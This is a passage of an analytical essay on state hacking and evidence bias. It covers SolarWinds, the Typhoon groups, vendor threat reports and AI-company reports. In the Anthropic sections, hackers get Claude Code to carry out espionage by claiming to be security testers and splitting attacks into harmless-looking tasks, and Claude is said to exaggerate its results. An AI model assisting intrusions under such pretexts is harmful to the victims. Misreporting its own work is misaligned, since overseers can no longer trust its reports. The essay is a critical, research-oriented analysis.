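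Theft can therefore be frequent even if the reported losses are exaggerated. The evidence for theft comes from intrusions that investigators traced and cases that prosecutors brought, and it does not depend on what the files were worth. In the four-step chain, that evidence bears on whether a state will try to steal a technology and whether it can succeed. It gives good reason to expect attempts on AI companies, especially if American University's *Blocking exports and raising tariffs is a bad defense against cyber espionage* (2025) is right that countries spy most on rivals in the same advanced industries. The $600 billion figure is an estimate of harm, and it does not help show that a theft will happen or how much a stolen model would be worth.

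## State hacking that skeptics underestimated, from SolarWinds to Salt Typhoon

In November 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had broken into its network. They were Russian spies who had come in through a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company. FireEye's records had shown Chinese hacking in decline in 2016, but three large Chinese operations became public in the four years after the SolarWinds discovery, one against Microsoft's Exchange email servers and two by groups called Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. No public evidence shows that any of the four operations killed anyone or destroyed equipment, which fits what skeptics about cyberwar had expected. But the hackers reached far more organizations than most skeptics had allowed for, and three of the four operations went unnoticed for years.

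### SolarWinds and its many numbers

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion, which organizations use to monitor their computer networks. Hackers entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. SolarWinds later found that the hackers had done a test run in October 2019, inserting code into Orion while the company's computers were building it. The updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 contained a hidden program, which customers installed with them. This is called a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches the victims through a supplier they trust.

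The US Justice Department had an early chance to catch the SolarWinds operation. In late May 2020 it noticed a server with a trial version of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system, but did not realize what it had found, according to a Wired investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. FireEye made the operation public that December. In April 2021 the US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and announced sanctions in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021).

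Journalists and officials used several numbers for the scale of the operation and often confused them. The first two below come from Krebs on Security (2020), which covered the story as it broke.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | Customers for all SolarWinds products |
| 33,000 | Customers using Orion |
| Up to 18,000 | Customers who downloaded an altered update |
| More than 16,000 | Computer systems that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted, according to the White House |
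| 9 agencies and about 100 companies | Organizations that the White House counted as compromised by February 2021 |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers hacked through the update, according to SolarWinds in May 2021 |

Fewer organizations were hacked than the 18,000 often given in news reports. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hidden program could not contact the hackers. SolarWinds estimated a much lower number from a sample of internet address lookups. The company had an interest in a low number, but Anne Neuberger, the official coordinating the response, had already given a similar one at a briefing (White House, 2021). Healey's statement that the hackers got access to 18,000 organizations is therefore too strong, though the figure of more than a hundred exploited is about right.

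Neuberger said the hackers had probably been able to take any file or email on a compromised network. Many of the hacked companies made technology themselves, so the hackers could have used their products to break into other networks. Only nine government agencies could say with confidence whether the hackers had been active in their systems, according to SC Media's summary of GAO's findings.

### Microsoft Exchange

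In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting four flaws in Exchange, its email software, which many organizations run on their own servers. Volexity, a security company, had spotted the attacks in January, about two months before Microsoft released a fix. The flaws let the hackers connect to a server from outside, gain higher privileges and install a web shell, a small program for controlling the server remotely. Fixing the flaws did not remove the web shells, so hackers who had already installed one could still get in. That July the White House attributed the operation, with high confidence, to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

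Press reports put the number of hacked organizations in the United States at 30,000 or more. That figure covers organizations where hackers had left a way in, and nobody knows how many mailboxes they went on to copy. In a call with reporters published by the White House (2021), an official worried more that criminals could study Microsoft's fix, work out the flaws and use them to spread ransomware. The official said the time left to protect servers was therefore "measured in hours, not days". Some criminals did this within weeks, but their attacks stayed small compared with the number of exposed servers.

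### Volt Typhoon in power, water and transport

Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed Volt Typhoon on May 24, 2023. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the start of the group's intrusions in Guam and on the American mainland to mid-2021. But in February 2024 American agencies, including the cybersecurity agency CISA, reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Their joint advisory on the group covers communications, energy, transport and water companies.

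The hackers usually got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as routers and firewalls. They then stole administrators' passwords and worked with tools already on the victim's computers, which left little malicious software to find. In some cases they may have avoided using a stolen password outside office hours, when it would have looked odd. At one organization they probably copied the password database three times in four years, apparently to keep their passwords current. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. The agencies concluded that the group was prepositioning, meaning it wanted access for later disruption.

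Some victims were small. In November 2023 the FBI told the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, that Chinese hackers had been in its systems for nearly ten months, according to CybelAngel's *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*. CybelAngel sells security services, but its account shows how a utility might never learn of an intrusion unless an outsider finds it.

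In early 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. The group shifted to another method. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, described it in October 2026 and named it Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) explains that the hackers connect to a target through a chain of hijacked home routers and other devices, and can build a new chain in less than two minutes. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, but their lead author warned against reading that as "a complete census". *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the operation affected Energy Department facilities.

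No public report shows that Volt Typhoon has shut anything down.

### Salt Typhoon in the phone companies

Salt Typhoon is a separate Chinese group that spies on telecommunications. American officials began investigating in late spring 2024, and the public learned of it that autumn. By then the hackers had entered at least nine American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. They collected records of who had called or texted whom, and when, for many customers. They also got the private communications of what officials called "a limited number of individuals", according to Fortune (2024), and targeted the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* describes how the hackers accessed parts of the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps and spent months inside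 the network of one state's Army National Guard.

The group had been active since at least 2019. An FBI official said in 2025 that it had targeted more than 600 organizations in 80 countries, according to Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present in critical networks*. That figure measures something different from the count of nine American providers, because a target may keep the hackers out or catch them early, as T-Mobile did. After months of searching, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system in a data center near Seattle and cut its cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

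Other companies had more trouble removing the hackers. In December 2024 officials confirmed that the hackers were still inside some networks and admitted not knowing the full extent of the intrusions, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The officials advised phone companies to change default passwords, among other things. In February 2026 the FBI still called the threat "very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *Salt Typhoon*.

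DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) ties the group to China's Ministry of State Security and to private contractors. China rejects such accusations. In August 2026 a House committee found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment and connections in the United States despite government crackdowns, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Chinese experts dismissed the committee's claims as baseless and ignorant of how global networks operate (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). They have a point about the routes, since a company can carry traffic without knowing what is in it. But American officials had blamed China long before the committee reported, so the attribution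 doesn't depend on its findings.

### How the skeptics did

Lawson and Valeriano responded to SolarWinds within days, in a December 2020 article for The American Conservative titled *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*. They called it "another major incident of cyber espionage" and objected to comparisons with Pearl Harbor. Nothing since has proved them wrong about that, and GAO also concluded that the hackers' primary purpose was espionage. Lawson and Valeriano admitted that nobody yet knew the scope, but at one point they overstated it themselves, writing of a violation of "almost every government agency", when the count two months later was nine agencies.

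The word "another" is the weak point of Lawson and Valeriano's article, because SolarWinds gave the SVR a different kind of access from APT1's. APT1 had to break into its 141 victims separately, whereas the SVR broke into one company and got potential access to thousands of networks, from which it could choose its targets. Neuberger called this "more than an isolated case of espionage" because someone with that much access could also disrupt things. Lawson and Valeriano were right that SolarWinds wasn't a catastrophe, but comparing it with one leaves out access that a state holds in reserve, which became the main worry about Volt Typhoon.

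These cases can also test other skeptics' theories. All four are consistent with Rid's claim that states use hacking for espionage, sabotage and subversion rather than war. Volt Typhoon arguably supports Gartzke's theory that disruption will be most useful alongside an ordinary war, since a state that expects such a war would want access beforehand. Maschmeyer expected hackers to face a trade-off between reach and secrecy. In the SolarWinds case, the SVR exploited well under 1 percent of the customers who had downloaded its malware and stayed hidden for months, while the hackers behind the Exchange attacks hit tens of thousands of organizations and were soon discovered. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon fit less well, since each got into many organizations and stayed for years. But neither has tried to cause damage, which is when Maschmeyer expected the trade-off to be hardest.

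Several skeptics were also too optimistic in assuming that hackers lose their access once the victim discovers them. Owners of Exchange servers could fix every flaw and still have a web shell, and phone companies knew about Salt Typhoon for months without being able to remove it. Volt Typhoon lost its network of routers and carried on with Silent Train. Gartzke's "use and lose" may still hold for a single flaw, but a patient group with many ways in can lose some of them and still have access.

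### How the alarmists did

Senator Richard Durbin called SolarWinds "virtually a declaration of war", but neither country treated it as one, and the United States responded with sanctions. In January 2021 the New York Times reported that the breach was "far broader than first believed" and might involve as many as 250 networks instead of a few dozen, according to Schneier on Security's *Latest on the SVR’s SolarWinds Hack* (2021). By February the official count was about 109. Yet in April the White House justified the sanctions by citing the ability of Russia's SVR to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 systems, in a passage quoted by Just Security. That figure measured potential access, and the government already had a much lower count of actual intrusions.

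Estimates of the two Typhoon groups' hacking have mostly grown. The number of American phone companies known to have been breached by Salt Typhoon rose from eight to nine in December 2024, and investigators moved the start of Volt Typhoon's intrusions back by at least two years. In 2024 the agencies wrote that Volt Typhoon took no data except passwords and information about the network. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs has since seen the group copy documents about military operations.

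The estimated number of SolarWinds victims fell over time, while the counts for Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon rose, largely because the first figures measured different things. SolarWinds had download records, so it could immediately give a maximum, and investigators worked down from there. Nobody had a list of everyone Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon might have reached, so investigators started with confirmed victims and added more as they found them. Readers can judge how an early figure is likely to change by checking whether it is a maximum, which usually falls, or a count of confirmed victims, which usually rises.

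Officials also described Volt Typhoon in superlatives for years while giving little evidence. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, called it and other Chinese groups the "defining threat of our generation", which no finding could confirm or refute. The narrower claim that the group was unusually skilled now has public support. Zetter, who had found the earlier descriptions hyperbolic, reports that the hackers often stay in a network for only hours or minutes and then erase their tracks. People who doubted the group's skill before October 2026 had good reason to, even though they were wrong.

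The control over information that helped officials exaggerate the threat from Iraq also helped them play down a real threat to American phone networks. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), CISA commissioned a report in 2022 that described the networks' weaknesses as "perilous", then withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks, but this is doubtful because the group was active by 2019. Two former officials also told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7, an old phone protocol and one of the weaknesses in the report, to get into the networks. New security rules might still have limited the damage.

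### Operations missing from the record

The public learned of a fifth operation only in August 2026, when the Justice Department exposed QTFY, a group run from a Chinese front company. Since 2018, the group had hacked NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Departments of Energy and Justice, and other targets, according to *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026). The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019.

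| Operation | Earliest known activity | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | December 2020 | Nearly 2 years |
| Exchange | January 2021 | March 2021 | About 2 months |
| Volt Typhoon | Early 2019 or before | May 2023 | At least 4 years |
| Salt Typhoon | 2019 or before | Autumn 2024 | About 5 years |
| QTFY | 2018 | August 2026 | About 8 years |

Four of these five operations were under way in 2019, but only SolarWinds was publicly known by the end of 2022. The second version of Maness and Valeriano's dataset, released in October 2022, covers the years up to 2020. It could not have included the other three operations, except for any parts already reported under another name. Anyone who used the data to estimate how often states break into American networks would therefore have got too low a number.

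The error is also systematic. Careless hackers get caught sooner, so a record of detected incidents contains too many of them and too few of the most skilled. The government also contributed to the delay for QTFY, because it knew about the group for years before telling the public.

These five cases can't show how large the undercount is, because they are famous examples rather than a representative sample. Insurers have a similar problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet, and they estimate the missing claims from past reporting delays. The same method would suggest that the record of state hacking since about 2022 is still far from complete, so a low count for those years is weak evidence that states held back. The estimate would still be too low, because the delays all come from operations that somebody eventually found.

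## What security vendors and AI companies choose to publish

Much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from threat-intelligence vendors such as FireEye, which exposed the SolarWinds operation. These companies track hacking groups, sell what they learn and publish some of it for free. Political scientists who count cyber attacks rely heavily on the free reports, so anything that affects what a vendor sees or publishes also affects their counts.

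### From a customer's network to a headline

Vendors learn about many intrusions from the networks of customers who run their security products, and these customers tend to be rich. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) found that leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for threat intelligence. Human rights groups usually can't afford that, so a hacker who attacks only small charities may never touch a machine that a vendor monitors.

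Security vendors reserve most of their findings for subscribers. According to Bouwman and colleagues, most vendors publish a small fraction of their reports as marketing, without the attached lists of "indicators of compromise", which are the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that reveal an intruder. Secrecy also has a security purpose, because hackers who learn that a vendor has spotted their addresses will change them.

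*A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, explains how vendors choose the few cases they publish. Buyers can't easily measure how well a security product works, so vendors advertise their skill with impressive investigations. The paper identifies three things that help: an unusual method, an important victim and a notorious attacker. Its evidence comes from public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent vendor. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that readers therefore hear about the "coolest" intrusions against the most prominent targets. A state group with a familiar name is especially useful, because reporters have heard of it and most vendors sell to North Americans who already see that state as an adversary.

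Chinese vendors report on a different set of adversaries. In July 2025 the security company QiAnXin announced that it had found a North American group spying on China's high-tech industries, as Cimpanu (2025) reported in *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT*. Even if QiAnXin and its American competitors were all right about the groups they name, a reader who followed only one side would get a lopsided picture.

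The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor sees half of all attacks on banks and 5 percent of attacks on charities, and publishes 10 percent of the bank cases and 2 percent of the charity cases. The public then hears about 5 percent of the attacks on banks and 0.1 percent of the attacks on charities. If hackers attacked both equally often, the public record would contain 50 attacks on banks for every attack on a charity, even though every report was accurate.

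### Attacks that vendors seldom write about

On October 1, 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, revealed that someone had put spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. Citizen Lab linked the operator to the Saudi government. Abdulaziz and the journalist Jamal Khashoggi had been planning a campaign against the Saudi crown prince. Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on October 2. Nobody has established whether the spying led to the murder.

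Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018 to find out how often vendors report on attacks like this. Vendors published 629 of the reports, and independent research centers such as Citizen Lab published the other 71. Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13 percent, discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists and nonprofit organizations, and 22 made such threats their main subject. Eight of the 629 tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected the equipment behind such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

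Vendors and independent centers also blamed different governments for the attacks on civil society.

| Government blamed | Vendors' reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
| Any other | 5 | 11 |

The independent researchers attributed three operations each to Ethiopia and Mexico. The vendors attributed none to either.

Both columns are biased samples. The independent centers specialize in civil society, as the three researchers acknowledge, and Deibert directs Citizen Lab, so he had a stake in the result. A more serious problem is that nobody knows the true share, so it is unclear whether 13 percent is too low.

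The best evidence that hackers target civil society more often than vendor reports suggest concerns APT28, a Russian group. In two separate counts of the targets of its phishing emails, civil society made up 21 percent and 36 percent, second only to governments or armed forces. Yet only 15 of the 57 vendor reports on APT28 mention civil society. In another case, Trend Micro listed a web address containing "tibetnews" in its technical evidence on a hacking group but did not discuss whether the group was targeting Tibetans.

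Paying customers may get a fuller account of attacks on civil society. In the paid reports that Bouwman and colleagues examined, civil society was the third most covered of 16 sectors, which surprised them because activists can't afford the service. So vendors notice many of these attacks. But a sector could rank third of 16 with about 13 percent of the coverage, so the ranking doesn't prove that vendors hide attacks on activists more than attacks on banks.

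The same selection can exaggerate one danger and hide another. China's share of the world's hacking may look larger than it is because vendors like to write about China, while Chinese attacks on Tibetans may look rarer than they are because vendors report less on people who don't buy their subscriptions.

### Two vendors tracking the same hackers

Vendors rarely let researchers compare their paid data. Bouwman and colleagues could make the comparison because one of them was an intern at an organization that subscribed to two market leaders. They analyzed 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018, and focused on 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track.

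The two vendors' lists for the same group had little in common, which suggests that at least one vendor had missed much of what the group was using. On average, the lists shared 2.8 percent of internet addresses, 4.0 percent of domain names and 2.5 percent of file fingerprints. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent. When an indicator appeared on both lists, the second vendor added it an average of more than a month after the first, though the researchers had only 44 shared indicators from which to measure the delay.

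Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose each of two vendors lists 1,000 of a group's addresses, and 50 are on both lists. If both had searched at random, the group would have about 20,000 addresses (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50), and each vendor would have found 5 percent of them. But each vendor mostly watches its own customers, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Vendors also use different names for the same hackers, and the researchers used a public list to match the names, which may contain mistakes. The method therefore can't give a reliable total, but one vendor's account of a group is still probably far from complete.

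Customers put little pressure on vendors to fix this. In interviews, 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence said they valued short, well-chosen lists that saved their analysts time. They worried about false alarms much more than missed attacks.

### The vendors' defense

Vendors can fairly answer that leaving things out doesn't make a published report false. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay agree that the problem is omission. They also found that vendors are cautious about blaming governments, because a public accusation can have repercussions for the company. Only about half of the vendors' reports linked an operation to a particular state with reasonable confidence.

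Competitors and customers can check some of what security vendors publish. If a vendor publishes indicators of compromise, any organization can search its own records for them, and rivals have an incentive to expose mistakes. Lindsay's skeptical study of Stuxnet relied mainly on reports by companies that had analyzed its code. Those reports also served as marketing, yet they supplied much of the evidence against the most alarming predictions of cyberwar.

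Governments have also confirmed some attributions. American prosecutors charged officers of the army unit that Mandiant had linked to APT1. CrowdStrike described APT28 as Russian in 2016, and an American indictment tied the group to Russian military intelligence in 2018. These indictments are some evidence that the vendors were right, but an indictment only alleges a crime, and prosecutors may have used the vendor's own evidence. Governments seldom announce that a vendor accused the wrong country, so a list of confirmed attributions will make vendors look more accurate than they are.

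### What an AI company can see

AI companies have begun to publish threat reports too, but they see a different part of the operation than security vendors do. A vendor usually watches the victim's network and has to work out who the attacker is and what they want. An AI company can read the attacker's requests to its model, sometimes before any attack, but may not learn what happened to the victim. It sees nothing if the attacker uses a competitor's model or runs a downloaded one on their own computers.

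The best-known of these reports, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a 2025 campaign in which hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. The hackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defenses, and they split the attacks into tasks that looked harmless individually. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

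Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but did not define a unit of work. If the estimate counts requests to the model, scanning a thousand machines counts for more than deciding to steal a database. The estimate also measures how the hackers divided the work between themselves and AI, not how much more they achieved than they would have without it. Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check everything.

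Critics objected that outsiders had almost nothing to check. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic named no victims, listed no indicators of compromise and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state, though it had "high confidence" in that judgment. Mandiant, by contrast, had published the locations and keyboard settings of APT1's computers. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding some of this information. The victims may have wanted privacy, and the hackers mostly used free, widely available tools, whose file fingerprints would not distinguish them from other users. But a list of internet addresses would have helped other companies, and Anthropic could have explained its attribution without exposing a victim.

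A reader in November 2025 therefore had good reason to believe that someone had used Claude this way, because Anthropic could observe that directly, but much less reason to be sure who it was. Anthropic's interests don't settle whether to trust its account, because admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing but also advertised how capable the product was. Like many vendors, Anthropic presented its own product as a remedy, arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense.

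### What Anthropic added in September 2026

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and contains more information that outsiders can use, including internet addresses and other indicators for several groups. Anthropic connected one of these groups to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that other companies had already described. The hackers tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to put malware on guests' devices, a method Microsoft had reported in July. Agreement between two companies with different data on an operation is better evidence than either company's word alone, although Anthropic knew of Microsoft's report when it published its own.

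The 2026 report also undermines one reason for trusting the 2025 attribution. Anthropic had described the earlier group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggests a state. In the 2026 report, it wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. For example, one French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organizations were undergraduates.

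Anthropic calls that Chinese-speaking group's operation espionage and describes the group taking citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but later says the group aimed its hands-on intrusions exclusively at victims in China. An outsider can't tell whether an automated process took the records or one of the statements is wrong.

Anthropic says its cases are "the most notable and novel" it has found, not typical ones. They show what some hackers can do with AI, but not how many hackers do it or how often they succeed. To estimate that, readers would need to know how many suspicious accounts Anthropic investigated and how many of those were used to break into anything. The headline of Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, fairly summarizes the most striking cases. Riley also reported that none of the intrusions needed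 a new technique, but the headline leaves this out. Anthropic added that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

In one case, Russian-speaking criminals tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its keys for paid access to several companies' models. They then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt failed and its systems were never breached. For the four-step chain, this is good evidence that somebody will try to get at unreleased models, though these were criminals rather than a state, and they wanted to use a model, not necessarily to copy its weights. It is weaker evidence about whether such attempts succeed, because the company reporting the failure was also the target. Anthropic's report also accuses seven Chinese AI labs of distillation,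 which Anthropic is better placed to observe because its own servers supply the answers used for it.

### The claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware

Academic work can have the same selection problems as vendor reports. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) presented what it called hard data on attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors were affiliated with MIT's business school, and two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

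The researchers had records of 2,811 ransomware attacks. They labeled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, which came to 2,272, or 80.83 percent of the total. This method does not require any evidence that AI played a part in a particular attack, so a group that used AI only for unrelated tasks would still have all its attacks counted.

The total also depends on a few labels. LockBit carried out 815 of the attacks, and without it the share falls to 52 percent. For Akira, which carried out 314, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page predicting that the group would use AI in 2025, after the period they were studying. They also gave NotPetya, the Russian program of 2017, as an example of an "AI-powered" attack, although it spread by ordinary automation.

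The wording became firmer as people repeated the claim, although nobody had added any evidence. The body of the paper says that 80.83 percent of attacks came from groups "utilizing AI", but the summary says that AI "drives" 80 percent of attacks. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the paper that autumn, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, pointed out that investigators still traced most incidents to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT then removed the paper, which was about seven months old, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, as Techzine reported in *Report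 on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

The 80 percent figure was worthless as a measure of 2023 and 2024, but its withdrawal was not evidence that criminals weren't using AI or wouldn't be by 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* used the episode to argue that companies should defend only against proven threats. Less than a year later, Anthropic described extortionists who stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

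### The claims for Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The company claimed a leap in two separate skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* observes that announcements like this one have fueled speculation about what AI will do next.

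*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assessed the two claims separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Some of the scores came from AI companies, including Anthropic. But the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

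Some skeptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they were relying partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The jump in exploitation ability makes break-ins easier and would also make the model's own weights more dangerous if stolen.

Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organizations may have been searching much harder. An organization that spent five times as much and found 3.6 times as many flaws would have found fewer per dollar, and the increase would not show that the new model was any better.

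The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, got much less from the model. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. But this was a hard test, because other AI tools had already searched the same code and may have left little to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget to search the same code, which no AI should have searched before.

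## Treating what an adversary can do as what it intends

Tests of Claude Mythos Preview measured what a hacker with the model could do, which leaves open whether anyone will do it. Defense analysts often combine the two in a formula, threat = capability × intent. Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it a little differently:

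threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies the two estimates, the perceived threat is zero if either estimate is zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons to the United Nations. That never happened, and Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent. The short version of the formula used today drops the words "perception" and "estimated", so readers can mistake the product of two guesses for a measurement.

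Security specialists have since added a third factor, opportunity. Robert M. Lee, who founded the industrial security company Dragos, counts something as a threat only if it combines opportunity, intent and capability. By that definition, an employee who leaks a secret by accident is not a threat, however much damage the leak does. A column in SecurityWeek points out that defenders create opportunity themselves by running vulnerable systems, so they can also reduce it. In the four-step chain, intent largely determines how likely an attempt is, while capability and opportunity determine how likely it is to succeed.

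### Setting intent to 1

Suppose an analyst scores two states on a scale from 0 to 1, with these made-up results:

| | Capability | Intent | Threat | Threat if intent = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| State B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Setting intent to 1 multiplies State A's score by ten and State B's by only 1.25, which reverses their order. A government that relied on the last column would prepare mainly for the wrong state. Few analysts write down a 1 for intent, but they get the same result when they describe everything an adversary could do without assessing what it intends to do.

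Governments have some good reasons to focus on what an adversary can do. In 1961, satellite photographs could show Soviet launch pads, but not what Soviet leaders had decided to do with them. Jervis, a political scientist who studied how leaders misjudge one another, argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that it is generally easier to judge how much harm another state could do than whether it will carry out a threat. Intentions can also change within days, after a coup or a border clash, whereas a missile force or a skilled hacking service takes years to build. A government that waits for hostile intent before preparing may be too late.

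Analysts also have a personal reason to treat capability as intent. One who misses an attack can expect an official inquiry, while one who predicts an attack that never comes can say that the warning worked. Governments face a similar imbalance. If being caught unprepared for an attack is 20 times as bad as preparing for one that doesn't happen, preparing makes sense whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. So a government that puts the chance at 10 percent should prepare, but it has no grounds for telling the public that an attack is coming.

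### Jervis and the realist reply

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how two states that both want peace can come to fear each other. One buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbor can't be sure what the weapons are for, so it buys some too. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes the neighbor knows this as well, so it can explain the neighbor's weapons only as preparation for an attack. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

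Realists reply that planning based on capability is still prudent, because a state that wrongly trusts its neighbor may not survive to correct the mistake. British leaders in the 1930s misjudged what Hitler wanted, with grave consequences. Jervis accepted that some states are aggressive and that reassuring them makes things worse. His argument therefore shows only that another state's weapons are ambiguous evidence of what it wants, not that trust is safer.

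Nobody plans on capability alone. Britain and France have nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but American planners don't prepare for an attack by either country. They judged intent when they chose whose missiles to count as threats. An analyst who claims to ignore intent has usually made the same judgment without stating it, which makes it harder for others to check.

### Why an intrusion does not reveal its purpose

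Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies Jervis's argument to hacking. A state can build a missile at home, but hackers who want to damage a particular power grid usually have to break into it well in advance to learn how it works. States also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked, the National Security Agency (NSA) got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their tools, past victims and future targets. Even a defensive intrusion like this threatens the victim, because the intruder could later decide to attack. The hackers who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would. A victim who can't tell whether an intrusion is meant for attack or defense may therefore "assume the worst", as Buchanan told Defense One (2017).

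Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham look for clues that might distinguish espionage from preparation for an attack in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). Hackers inside an industrial control system are more likely to be preparing an attack than collecting secrets. A small test attack, or a sudden increase in messages between the hackers and their malware, might also be a sign of preparation. None of these clues is reliable. There is some evidence that the intrusion behind the first Ukrainian blackout began as espionage and turned into an attack later. If so, there was no plan for a blackout at first, and even a perfect investigation of the early intrusion would not have found one.

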